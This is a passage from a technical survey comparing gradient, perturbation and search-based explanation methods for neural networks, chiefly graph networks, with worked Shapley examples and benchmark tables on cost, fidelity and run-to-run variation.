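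Changing the baseline requires no extra passes. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, Kim and colleagues replaced the black baseline with a blurred copy of the picture, and the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients rose from 0.156 to 0.304. This closed most of the gap to the spectral variant, which scored 0.345 with a black baseline.

In a smaller trial on text, the extra passes of Integrated Gradients helped less consistently. It beat the single-pass Input×Gradient on three of four model-dataset pairings. On the fourth, which paired film reviews with BERT-large, the largest model in the trial, Integrated Gradients scored 0.162 and Input×Gradient scored 0.195.

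## The case for perturbation methods

Supporters of perturbation methods argue that the way to learn what a feature does is to remove it and see how the prediction changes. An analyst looking at a flagged transaction, for example, wants to know what the model would predict without the payment token, but a derivative only describes the effect of a tiny change, such as very slightly weakening the token link.

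Gradient and perturbation methods differ most when the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. For example, the output of the model $f = \min(1, 2x)$ is flat from $x = 0.5$ upwards, so at $x = 1$ the derivative is zero, and Saliency and Input×Gradient both score the feature at zero. Yet setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Agarwal and colleagues name saturation and noise as common faults of gradient explanations. Ying and colleagues argue that graphs make the problem worse, because an edge is either present or absent, and the gradient may be large only in a narrow interval between the two. They concluded in 2019 that gradient methods are unsuitable for graph networks.

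That conclusion was too strong. Input×Gradient did at least as well as their own GNNExplainer in the July 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues. Integrated Gradients also handles the example above correctly, because it averages the gradient along the path from zero. The gradient is 2 along the first half and 0 along the second, so the average is 1. Saturation is a good reason not to rely on the gradient at a single point, but it doesn't rule out gradient methods.

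### Occlusion

Occlusion scores each feature by the drop in the output when that feature alone is removed:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

With $n$ features, this takes $n + 1$ forward passes and no backward passes. The passes are independent, so a GPU can run many of them in parallel.

The computation needed on a graph depends on how many edges can affect the prediction. *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) counted these edges for 100 predictions on each of six datasets. The average was 159 on Cora and 858 on a graph of Facebook pages, so occlusion would need an average of 160 and 859 passes. The largest count was 10,530 edges, in a network of physics co-authors. These counts exclude edges that lie within two steps of the explained node but whose messages cannot reach it through two layers. Such edges make up 63% of the nearby edges on Cora and 87% on the Facebook graph.

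An explainer can simply remove an edge, but it has to replace a node feature with another value because the network requires a number for every feature. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) uses the feature's average over the dataset. Zero is another common choice, and the two replacements can give different scores for the same feature.

Occlusion's main weakness is that it removes only one feature at a time. In the earlier case where either the payment token or the shipping address is enough to trigger a flag, both score zero. Ying and colleagues give a similar example from graphs, where an edge matters only if a second path exists to close a cycle. To detect such combinations, an explainer has to remove several features together.

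### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes random groups of features and fits a simple model to the results. It works in four steps:

1. Draw many random lists $z$ of ones and zeros, where $z_i = 1$ means that feature $i$ stays.
2. Run the network on each altered input and record the output $f(z)$.
3. Give each sample a weight $\pi(z)$, higher for inputs closer to the original.
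4. Fit a linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ by minimising $\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$.

The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Each sample requires one forward pass, so the user sets the total compute by choosing the number of samples. Like occlusion, LIME can explain a model that returns only predictions.

The weights are the method's weak point because nothing in the method determines how quickly they should fall as inputs get further from the original. A different choice can change the scores even though the network's outputs are the same.

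### Shapley values

Shapley values remove that freedom. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output when the features join one by one, taken over every possible order of joining. For $n$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

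where $N$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose three edges of transaction T matter, those to its payment token, buyer account and shipping address, and the model gives these fraud probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Edges kept | Fraud probability |
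|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| Token | 0.82 |
| Account | 0.10 |
| Address | 0.64 |
| Token, account | 0.94 |
| Token, address | 0.88 |
| Account, address | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.94 |

If the token joins first, it raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.82, a gain of 0.78. If it joins after the account, it adds 0.84. After the address, or after both, it adds only 0.24. The token comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and each of the two middle cases accounts for a sixth, so

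$$\phi_{\text{token}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.78) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.84) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.24) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.24) = 0.52$$

The same calculation for the other two edges gives:

| Edge | Shapley value | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Account | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Address | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.90, the difference between the prediction with all three edges and the prediction with none. Occlusion gives the address a score of zero because removing it doesn't change the prediction while the token is still there. That is the right answer for an analyst who wants to know whether the flag would remain without the address, but it doesn't show that the address alone raises the probability to 0.64.

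Duval and Malliaros list four conditions that only the Shapley value meets in full. The scores add up to the total being divided, features that always contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two games.

The exact calculation needs the output for every subset, or $2^n$ forward passes. With Cora's average of 159 edges that is about $7 \times 10^{47}$, so in practice explainers estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but with the weights

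$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The coefficients equal the Shapley values if they are fitted to all subsets with these weights and the fit matches the outputs for the empty and full sets exactly. With 30 features, a one-feature subset has about 40 million times the weight of a 15-feature subset. But there are only 30 one-feature subsets and about 155 million 15-feature subsets, so the 15-feature subsets together have about an eighth of the total weight of the one-feature subsets, which is too much to ignore.

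### GNNExplainer's optimised mask

GNNExplainer gives every edge an adjustable weight and tunes all the weights together, instead of trying separate subsets of edges. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, describe the procedure that most explainers of this kind share. The explainer creates a mask with a starting value for each edge and multiplies each edge by its value. It then runs the model on the masked graph, computes a loss, and changes the mask in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the $k$ edges with the highest values form the explanation.

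For GNNExplainer, the core of the loss is

$$\min_M \; -\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big)$$

where $A$ holds the graph's edges, $M$ the mask, $\sigma$ squeezes each mask value into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies edge by edge. This term rewards masks that keep the predicted class $\hat{y}$ probable. By itself it would often be content to keep most of the graph, so Ying and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the mask values and another that pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

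GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. Multiplying each feature by its mask value would overlook features that matter because they are zero, as Input×Gradient does. Ying and colleagues therefore replace a masked feature with a value drawn at random from those it takes at other nodes in the neighbourhood, so masking a zero has an effect if zero is unusual there.

Each change to the mask requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every mask value, so 200 rounds take 200 backward passes as well as 200 forward ones. GNNExplainer therefore needs access to the model's internals, though the label "perturbation method" obscures the backward passes and has encouraged people to think otherwise. Ying and colleagues call it "model-agnostic" because it works with any design of graph network. Someone who can only send inputs and receive predictions could not run it. They could instead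 estimate each gradient by slightly changing one mask value at a time, if the service accepted edges with fractional weights, but on an average Cora prediction this would take 160 forward passes per round, or 32,000 for 200 rounds.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Average Cora prediction (159 edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $n + 1$ | 0 | 160 |
| LIME or sampled Shapley values | one per sample | 0 | 10,000 with 10,000 samples |
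| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 0 | about $7 \times 10^{47}$ |
| GNNExplainer | one per round | one per round | 400 with 200 rounds |

Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, therefore needs fewer passes on Cora than GNNExplainer does.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves an even closer link between GNNExplainer and the gradient methods for models whose output, before the final conversion to a probability, is a sum with one term for each neighbour. In such a model, the subgraph that minimises GNNExplainer's loss, ignoring the penalties, contains exactly the edges with a positive Input×Gradient score, because adding a positive term always makes the predicted class more probable and adding a negative one always makes it less probable. GNNExplainer therefore uses 200 rounds of optimisation to select edges that a single backward pass could have identified. The optimised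 mask also loses information, because it gives every positive edge full weight, regardless of the size of its contribution. The two methods can disagree in networks with several non-linear layers, so any benefit from the extra computation would have to appear there.

### GraphSVX and GNNShap

Duval and Malliaros built GraphSVX to estimate Shapley values for the explained node's features and for the nodes around it. Unlike removing edges or pixels, removing nodes can make a distant node seem useless. If a sample keeps a node three steps away but removes the nodes in between, the distant node's messages cannot reach the explained node. GraphSVX restores one shortest path between them and gives the nodes on that path average feature values. On two synthetic datasets where distant nodes matter, this improved accuracy by 19% on average.

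GraphSVX was timed against GNNExplainer on four synthetic graphs with planted patterns. The patterns are houses in BA-Shapes and BA-Community, six-node rings in Tree-Cycles, and three-by-three grids in Tree-Grid.

| Dataset | GraphSVX, seconds per node | GraphSVX samples | GNNExplainer, seconds per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 2.12 | 400 | 6.63 |
| BA-Community | 8.31 | 800 | 7.08 |
| Tree-Cycles | 3.65 | 1,400 | 6.89 |
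| Tree-Grid | 6.22 | 1,500 | 7.31 |

GraphSVX was faster on three of the four, and it found the planted patterns more accurately than its rivals on five of six tasks. Duval and Malliaros also added meaningless features to Cora and PubMed, another citation network, retrained the models, and counted how many of them each explainer ranked among the most important features. GraphSVX ranked almost none of them that highly, and generally fewer than LIME, SHAP or GNNExplainer did. When the test used meaningless nodes instead, GNNExplainer did almost as well as GraphSVX.

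GraphSVX draws most of its samples from very small and very large subsets. Akkas's GNNShap treats edges as the players and samples subsets of every size, in proportion to the total weight of each size. It also runs the samples in large batches, which cut the time for 100 explanations on Cora from 519 seconds to 6.7 seconds. The table compares the methods on Cora and on a Reddit graph with about 115 million edges. The times are totals for 100 nodes, and the fidelity scores use the probability version.

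| Explainer | Cora, seconds | Cora, fidelity− | Cora, fidelity+ | Reddit, seconds | Reddit, fidelity− | Reddit, fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.35 | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.56 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| GNNExplainer, 200 rounds | 96.4 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 102 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| GraphSVX, 1,000 samples | 908 | 0.074 | 0.178 | over 5 hours | – | – |
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 6.7 | 0.009 | 0.206 | 178 | 0.010 | 0.061 |
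| GNNShap, 50,000 samples | 22.6 | 0.008 | 0.206 | 851 | 0.008 | 0.066 |

On Cora, GNNShap with 10,000 samples takes about 19 times as long as saliency and achieves roughly double the fidelity+. It is 14 times as fast as GNNExplainer, even though it evaluates thousands of subgraphs for each node, because samples can run in parallel while GNNExplainer's rounds must run one after another. This speed advantage shrinks as graphs grow. On Reddit, where a prediction depends on 7,238 edges on average, GNNShap is slower than GNNExplainer, but its scores are still much better.

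GNNShap had the best fidelity− on all six of the main datasets and the best fidelity+ on all but PubMed, where GraphSVX scored 0.138 to GNNShap's 0.136. The results are good evidence for sampled Shapley values, with two reservations. First, the fidelity− scores in the table come from removing only the lowest-ranked 30% of edges, which tests whether an explainer can identify edges that don't matter, not whether a small explanation is sufficient. GNNShap also led at the other sparsity levels that Akkas tried, and on most graphs removing the lowest-ranked 70% of edges changed the predictions by only about 2%, but that still leaves about 48 edges in an average Cora explanation. Second, the only gradient method in the comparison was saliency, computed on node features and then converted into edge scores. Input×Gradient, which did far better than saliency in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues,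 was not included, so the gap between GNNShap and the best fast method may be smaller than it appears in the table.

GNNExplainer does much worse in the table. Saliency beats it on both scores on all six main datasets, in well under a hundredth of the time. The case for perturbation is therefore stronger for sampling than for optimised masks.

### Variation between runs

For the same model and input, occlusion gives the same scores every time, while sampled and optimised explanations can change from one run to the next.

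Sampled methods vary between runs because they draw different subsets. Akkas repeated every experiment five times, and GNNShap's average fidelity barely changed, which is reassuring about its overall quality. Individual masks could still vary, because differences between them can cancel out in an average over 100 nodes. Akkas also notes that sampling does not guarantee the accuracy of the estimated Shapley values.

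For optimised masks, the variation comes from the starting point. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) describes the usual procedure as gradient descent from random starting values. The loss has many local minima, meaning masks that no small change would improve, and different starting values can lead to different ones. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the minima GNNExplainer reaches are often good explanations. In *GNNX-BENCH*, a benchmark of perturbation explainers, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) state that an explainer started from different random seeds gives dissimilar explanations of the same model. They measure agreement as the number of edges two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two ten-edge explanations with six edges in common would score 6/14, or 0.43.

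Their results were mixed for explainers that search for a small change to the graph that would flip the prediction. On a dataset of molecules screened for activity against HIV, agreement between runs with different seeds was 0.84 to 0.96 for RCExplainer, but only about 0.20 for CLEAR. The high figures overstate how well the explanations agree, because they are calculated on whole altered graphs. If two runs each delete a different edge from a 20-edge molecule, their explanations disagree completely, but the altered graphs still share 18 of 20 edges and score 0.90.

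Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) report the most recent study of GNNExplainer's dependence on seeds in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*. They trained three kinds of graph network to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs, which place links at random, from Barabási–Albert graphs, where a few nodes collect many links. Each node had four features: its degree (number of links), the average degree of its neighbours, how densely its neighbours are linked to each other, and its core number, which measures how deep it sits in a well-connected part of the graph. Every network classified the graphs perfectly, but the importance GNNExplainer gave to the features changed with the seed, in some cases drastically. Degree was often not the top feature, although the two types of graph differ mainly in their degrees.

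This is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it first appears, because the seed that Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov changed also set the network's starting weights, so each seed produced a different model. They acknowledge that the model, the explainer or both could have caused the change. Two models can reach perfect accuracy by relying on different features, and a faithful explainer should then give different answers. For example, one network could use degree and another could use core number. If every new node in a Barabási–Albert graph arrives with three links, almost all nodes have a core number of 3, while core numbers in an Erdős–Rényi graph vary, so core number alone could separate the two types. A clean test has to keep the model fixed and rerun only the explainer. Nerini and colleagues did this, and their advice to run GNNExplainer several times before relying on it has firmer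 support.

### The price of steadier explanations

Defenders of these methods reply that random variation is easy to reduce by drawing more samples or averaging several runs. This is true for sampling, but the random error typically falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

When GNNShap went from 10,000 to 50,000 samples on Cora, the time more than tripled and fidelity+ stayed at 0.206. On Reddit, the same increase raised fidelity+ from 0.061 to 0.066 and took almost five times as long. Reddit probably benefits because the linear model has to estimate one coefficient per edge, and 10,000 samples are too few for the largest Reddit neighbourhood, which has 10,471 edges. Larger graphs therefore need more samples, and each pass also takes longer.

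More samples can also lower the measured quality. On Tree-Cycles, GraphSVX found 83% of the planted pattern with 500 samples, 95% with 1,500 and 88% with 3,000. A version that tried nearly all combinations reached 87%. More samples bring the estimate closer to the true Shapley values, but those values don't have to match the planted pattern. The smaller samples emphasize very small and very large subsets, which may have suited this test better.

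Averaging GNNExplainer's masks multiplies its running time by the number of runs. At Akkas's figure of about 0.96 seconds per Cora node, ten runs would take nearly ten seconds, against 0.0035 seconds for saliency and 0.07 for GNNShap. The average may also be a poor explanation. Suppose the token edges and the address edges are each sufficient for a flag, and half the runs highlight one set and half the other. The averaged mask gives both sets a middling score, and the top few edges may be a mixture that is not sufficient. Fixing the starting values makes the output repeatable without adding running time, but the explanation still depends on which values the user fixed.

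## The case for searching over subsets of features

An explainer shows the user a set of features, such as three edges or ten words. Gradient and perturbation methods usually choose that set by scoring each feature separately and keeping the top few. Supporters of search methods object that features act together, so the highest-scoring features may not form the best set. They argue that the explainer should search over sets directly.

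In transaction T, no single ranking of the three edges can give both the right pair for sufficiency and the right pair for necessity. The edges' Shapley values were 0.52 for the token, 0.31 for the address and 0.07 for the account, so a user who wants two edges would keep the token and the address. By themselves, these give a fraud probability of 0.88. The token and the account are the better pair for sufficiency because they give 0.94, as much as all three edges together. For necessity, the token and the address are the right choice, because removing them lowers the probability to 0.10, while removing the token and the account leaves it at 0.64.

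Images raise the same difficulty. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *Less is More* that image regions can repeat, strengthen or work against each other's evidence. They therefore build the explanation one region at a time, judging each new region by what it adds to those already chosen.

With three edges, it is easy to check every pair. But there are 10,272,278,170 ways to choose 10 edges out of 50, and testing them all at 1,000 passes a second would take about four months. An average Cora prediction involves 159 edges, which gives about $2 \times 10^{15}$ sets of ten. A search method can only try a tiny fraction of these, so its value depends on how well it chooses them.

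### Tree search in SubgraphX

SubgraphX starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time. The possible removals form a tree, with the full graph at the root and a smaller subgraph at each branch. If a removal splits the graph into pieces, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so its explanations are always connected. A path ends when the subgraph is small enough to serve as an explanation. SubgraphX follows 20 paths and returns the best-scoring of the subgraphs they end in.

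At each step along a path it chooses the removal $a$ that maximises

$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph that the removal produces, $C(a)$ is the number of earlier paths that made the same removal at this point, and $Q(a)$ is the average final score of those paths. The sum is over all removals available at this point. The constant $\lambda$, which is 5 or 10 in the experiments, controls how much the search explores.

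Suppose $\lambda$ is 5. Four earlier paths removed atom A from a molecule and ended with an average score of 0.20, while one path removed atom B and ended with 0.15. If the immediate scores are 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, the rule gives A a value of 0.87 and B a value of 1.55. The next path removes B, which has a lower average score than A but has been tried less often. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the search favors removals that have scored well.

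SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value. It treats the whole subgraph as one player and each nearby outside node as another, counting a node as nearby if it is within as many steps of the subgraph as the network has layers. It draws a random group of these outside nodes, runs the model on the group with and without the subgraph, and records the difference in output. The score is the average difference over 100 draws.

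SubgraphX considers up to 12 removals at each step and scores each removal with 100 draws. Each draw takes two forward passes, so one step takes up to 2,400. Cutting a 25-atom molecule down to 14 atoms takes up to 11 steps, or 26,400 passes for the first path. Later paths can reuse scores where they overlap with earlier ones, but 20 paths that shared only the first step would need about 480,000 passes. Because SubgraphX uses only forward passes, it can explain a model that returns only predictions.

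*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* reports the average time per molecule over 50 molecules from BBBP, a dataset of compounds labeled by whether they can cross from the blood into the brain. Fidelity here is the probability version of fidelity+.

| Explainer | Time per molecule | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, exact Shapley values | over 10 hours | – |
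| Tree search, 1,000 draws from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, 100 draws from nearby nodes | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX took nearly five times as long as GNNExplainer and scored about three times as high on fidelity. The paper calls its fidelity "300% higher" than the other two explainers', but three times as high is 200% higher. It also says its approximations make the search 11 times faster than drawing from all nodes, but nearly all of that gain comes from taking 100 draws instead of 1,000. Drawing only from nearby nodes may make 100 draws enough, but the table has no run with 100 draws from all nodes to test this.

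The comparison with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also gives SubgraphX an advantage. The test removes nodes, up to the same maximum for every explainer. SubgraphX chooses nodes directly, but GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges, so each edge they select uses up two nodes unless it shares an end with another selected edge. This advantage is probably too small to explain a gap of 0.36. SubgraphX also had the highest fidelity in five of the paper's six combinations of dataset and model, across a range of explanation sizes. The other methods in those tests included the same tree search with the model's plain prediction as the score, so the Shapley scoring contributes something beyond the search.

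The user can trade quality for speed by changing which removals the search considers. On BBBP molecules, trying the atoms with the fewest bonds first took 107 seconds and gave a fidelity of 0.66, while trying those with the most bonds first took 22 seconds and gave 0.61. Removing a well-connected atom often splits the molecule and discards several atoms at once, which probably shortens the search path. Running nearly five times faster seems worth the loss of 0.05 in fidelity, but the paper uses the slower order for all but one of its models.

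Requiring explanations to be connected subgraphs makes them easier to read and leaves fewer sets to search, but it can also exclude the right answer. For example, nitro groups tend to make a molecule mutagenic. If a model relies on two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule, a connected subgraph has to leave one out or include all the atoms in between.

### Growing a subgraph edge by edge

A search can also start from nothing and add features. Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, begin at the explained node and repeatedly add a neighbouring edge, choosing the one that most increases the total interaction among the edges selected so far. For a pair of edges $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

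$$B(i,j) = \phi(\{i,j\}) - \phi(i) - \phi(j)$$

where $\phi(\{i,j\})$ is the Shapley value of the pair acting as one player, and $\phi(i)$ and $\phi(j)$ are the values each edge has when the other is absent. For T's token and address, these are 0.84, 0.81 and 0.60, so the interaction is −0.57, which means that the two edges largely duplicate each other. For the token and the account it is +0.03. GISExplainer adds up the absolute values over all groups of edges in the subgraph, so duplication counts as much as cooperation.

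The number of groups doubles with every added edge, which makes the method extremely slow. Xian and colleagues timed it on five test nodes from Cora, and the average was 48,242 seconds, or more than 13 hours. Ignoring groups of edges that are not connected cut this to 3,154 seconds, still almost an hour. On PubMed, the faster version took 6,420 seconds and the original ran out of memory.

GISExplainer's fidelity on Cora was 18.2%, against 9.2% for SubgraphX and 6.0% for GNNExplainer. PGM-Explainer, a perturbation method that fits a probabilistic model to the results of random changes, scored 12.2%. However, the explanations differed greatly in size. SubgraphX kept about 9% of the edges, GISExplainer 15%, GNNExplainer 50% and PGM-Explainer 74%. Smaller explanations tend to score lower, which makes SubgraphX's lead over GNNExplainer more impressive and its deficit against PGM-Explainer only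 weak evidence that it is the worse method. The scores also come from only 20 test nodes.

### Searching text with a fixed number of passes

A search that runs longer than other explainers might score better only because it uses more computation. To control for this, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, limited most explainers to the same number of forward and backward passes, about 1,000. They explained 500 inputs from each of six text classification datasets. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency with explanations of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text, and averaged the results.

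Their simplest search method draws random sets of the required size, tests each one and keeps the best. Their strongest, Parallel Local Search, improves on its random starting points:

1. Draw a random set of $k$ words and compute its score.
2. Swap one word in the set for one outside it. If the search has already tried the resulting set, keep swapping until it reaches a new one.
3. Score the new set, and move to it only if it is better.
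4. Repeat until the passes run out.

Ten of these searches run in parallel with 100 passes each. They share a record of the sets already tried, and the user gets the best set any of them found.

Three other searches use extra information to choose which subsets to test. Gradient Search adjusts a soft mask by gradient descent and tests hard masks drawn from it. Taylor Search uses gradients to predict which swap will help most. Ordered Search uses a quarter of its passes to run LIME, then tests sets in an order based on LIME's scores. Hase and colleagues also included Anchors, a 2018 method by the inventors of LIME, which looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when the other words vary.

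The table gives scores in percentage points for normally trained models. The last column shows the time taken to produce 500 explanations of one size on Evidence Inference, the dataset with the longest texts.

| Explainer | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency (low is good) | FEVER, comprehensiveness | MultiRC, comprehensiveness | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 16.8 | 20.8 | 17.8 | 15.5 | 11 |
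| Anchors | 29.9 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 24.5 | 17 |
| Gradient Search | 30.0 | 5.1 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 10 |
| Taylor Search | 46.3 | 6.0 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 5 |
| Ordered Search | 51.6 | 0.1 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 3 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 2.2 | 33.9 | 39.8 | 2.5 |
| Random search | 55.8 | −0.6 | 32.5 | 35.3 | 5 |
| Parallel Local Search | 72.8 | −1.2 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 5 |

Parallel Local Search has the best score in every column. Its largest lead over LIME in comprehensiveness is almost 21 points, on BoolQ, while on MultiRC it leads by only 0.2.

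More surprisingly, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets and two kinds of model (one trained normally and one also trained on texts with words removed). Both methods use their passes on texts with words removed at random. LIME then fits a linear model to the results and never tests its top words as a set, while random search returns a set it has tested. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, beating random search in seven of the ten comparisons.

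None of the guided searches beat Parallel Local Search on any dataset, and on BoolQ all three did worse than random search on both scores. The guidance has the same weaknesses as the methods it comes from. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, but these searches can only keep or hide a whole word. Ordered Search inherits LIME's assumption that each word contributes separately. The sets at the top of its list also differ only in their least important words, so it probably uses most of its passes on close copies of LIME's answer.

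These results are weaker evidence against fast gradient methods than they seem. Integrated Gradients used 498 steps, so its low scores don't come from a lack of computation. The single-pass gradient method scored only 2.4 for comprehensiveness on BoolQ, but it summed the raw derivatives for each word, whereas Input×Gradient would first multiply them by the input. The search methods also had the advantage of optimising the scores that Hase and colleagues used to judge them.

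On SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences, Hase and colleagues tested every possible set for the 500 shortest sentences so that they could compare the searches with the true optimum. The best possible comprehensiveness was 56.29. Parallel Local Search reached 56.28, random search 56.11, and LIME 52.42. This was an easy test because a ten-word sentence has only 252 sets of five words, so 1,000 passes are enough to try them all. A BoolQ passage of 120 tokens has about 3.7 billion sets of six, and nobody knows how close the search comes to the best of those.

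### When the passes have to cover several sizes

In the main test, LIME got 1,000 passes in total, while the search methods got 1,000 for each of the four explanation sizes, or 4,000 in all. This is because LIME ranks every word once and the user can cut that ranking to any size, whereas a search has to start again for each size.

Hase and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 1,000 passes in total, which left the searches 250 for each size. Search won 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won 8. Six of LIME's wins were for comprehensiveness on FEVER, MultiRC and Evidence Inference, the datasets with the longest texts. On MultiRC with normally trained models, Parallel Local Search's score fell from 40.0 to 28.4, below both random search (32.3) and LIME (39.8). Each of its ten searches had only 25 passes, too few to get far from a random starting point in a text of more than 300 tokens.

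The local search is therefore the better choice for a user who wants one explanation of a known size and can wait. On the longest texts, the reported times work out to about 36 seconds per explanation, against 18 for LIME. Producing explanations of all four sizes at full quality would take about 144 seconds with the search, but still only 18 with LIME. LIME would be better for someone who wants to adjust the explanation's size on screen, especially for long documents.

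### The model that counts eights

De Cao and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a search for a small set of features preserving the prediction can leave out features the model used. In their example, a model decides whether a list of digits has more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to produce the answer "more 8s", so a search may return just that digit, even though the model counted all the 8s and 1s.

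Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not the search. If users want every feature the model relied on, researchers should define a score for that and search for the set that maximises it. This is a fair defence of searching as a technique, but it doesn't help someone whose search tool has just returned a single 8. Searching for a necessary set, one whose removal changes the answer, partly solves this problem. If the list has five 8s and two 1s, such a set has to include at least three 8s.

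### Greedy search on images

Recent work on search has concentrated on images, where an explainer first divides the picture into 50 or 100 regions. Greedy search adds the region that most improves the score, then tests all the remaining regions again to find the next one. Let $G(X)$ be the model's confidence when it sees only the regions in $X$, and $U$ the set of all regions. The usual score combines sufficiency and necessity:

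$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

Testing a set of regions takes two new passes through the network, one with only the chosen regions and one with only the others. Ordering $n$ regions requires testing $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1$ sets, which takes $n(n+1)$ passes. This is 2,550 passes for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100, so doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the computation.

Researchers often justified greedy search with a theorem about scores that have diminishing returns, where a region adds less the more regions are already in the set. If adding a region also never lowers the score, greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the theorem does not apply to $F$. Adding a region $e$ to an empty set raises $F$ by $G(\{e\}) - G(\varnothing) + G(U) - G(U \setminus \{e\})$, and adding it after all the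 others raises $F$ by the same amount. Under diminishing returns, this gain could never increase as the set grew, so it would have to stay constant throughout. The theorem could therefore hold only if the regions did not interact, and then there would be no need to search. Greedy search can still work well, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

PhaseWin is a faster version of greedy search. In each round, it tests all the remaining regions, accepts the best one, and compares the others with it. It discards weak regions, sets middling ones aside for a later round, and retests only the promising ones as it adds them. When the gains from the promising regions become too small, it starts a new round.

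Gu and colleagues compared it with other explainers on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that the image model CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly. Insertion and deletion are the model's average confidence as regions are added or removed, respectively, in order of importance. The last column, μ-fidelity, measures how well the importance assigned to random parts of the picture matches the drop in confidence when those parts are removed.

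| Explainer | Passes | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | μ-fidelity (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | – | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.189 |
| Grad-ECLIP | – | 0.649 | 0.279 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676 | 0.262 | 0.160 |
| Greedy search | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 |

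RISE and HSIC are perturbation methods that hide random parts of the picture. Greedy search scores much better than both on insertion and deletion, and it needs about a third as many passes as RISE. It used fewer than the expected 2,550 passes, probably because this version builds the ranking from both ends at once. Chen and colleagues introduced this shortcut and found it to be 1.6 times as fast. PhaseWin needs half as many passes as greedy search, but scores about 0.025 worse on both insertion and deletion and very slightly worse on μ-fidelity.

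Two results in the table favour gradient methods. Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method designed for CLIP, beats RISE on all three scores without thousands of passes. Saliency and Integrated Gradients rank highest on μ-fidelity, the only one of the three scores that doesn't depend on adding or removing regions in order.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, had tested an earlier version on object detection, where the model also has to locate each object. These are the results on MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes:

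| Explainer | Passes | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.244 |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.441 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 537 | 0.479 |
| Greedy search, 50 regions | 2,549 | 0.520 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,853 | 0.514 |
| Greedy search, 100 regions | 10,100 | 0.546 |

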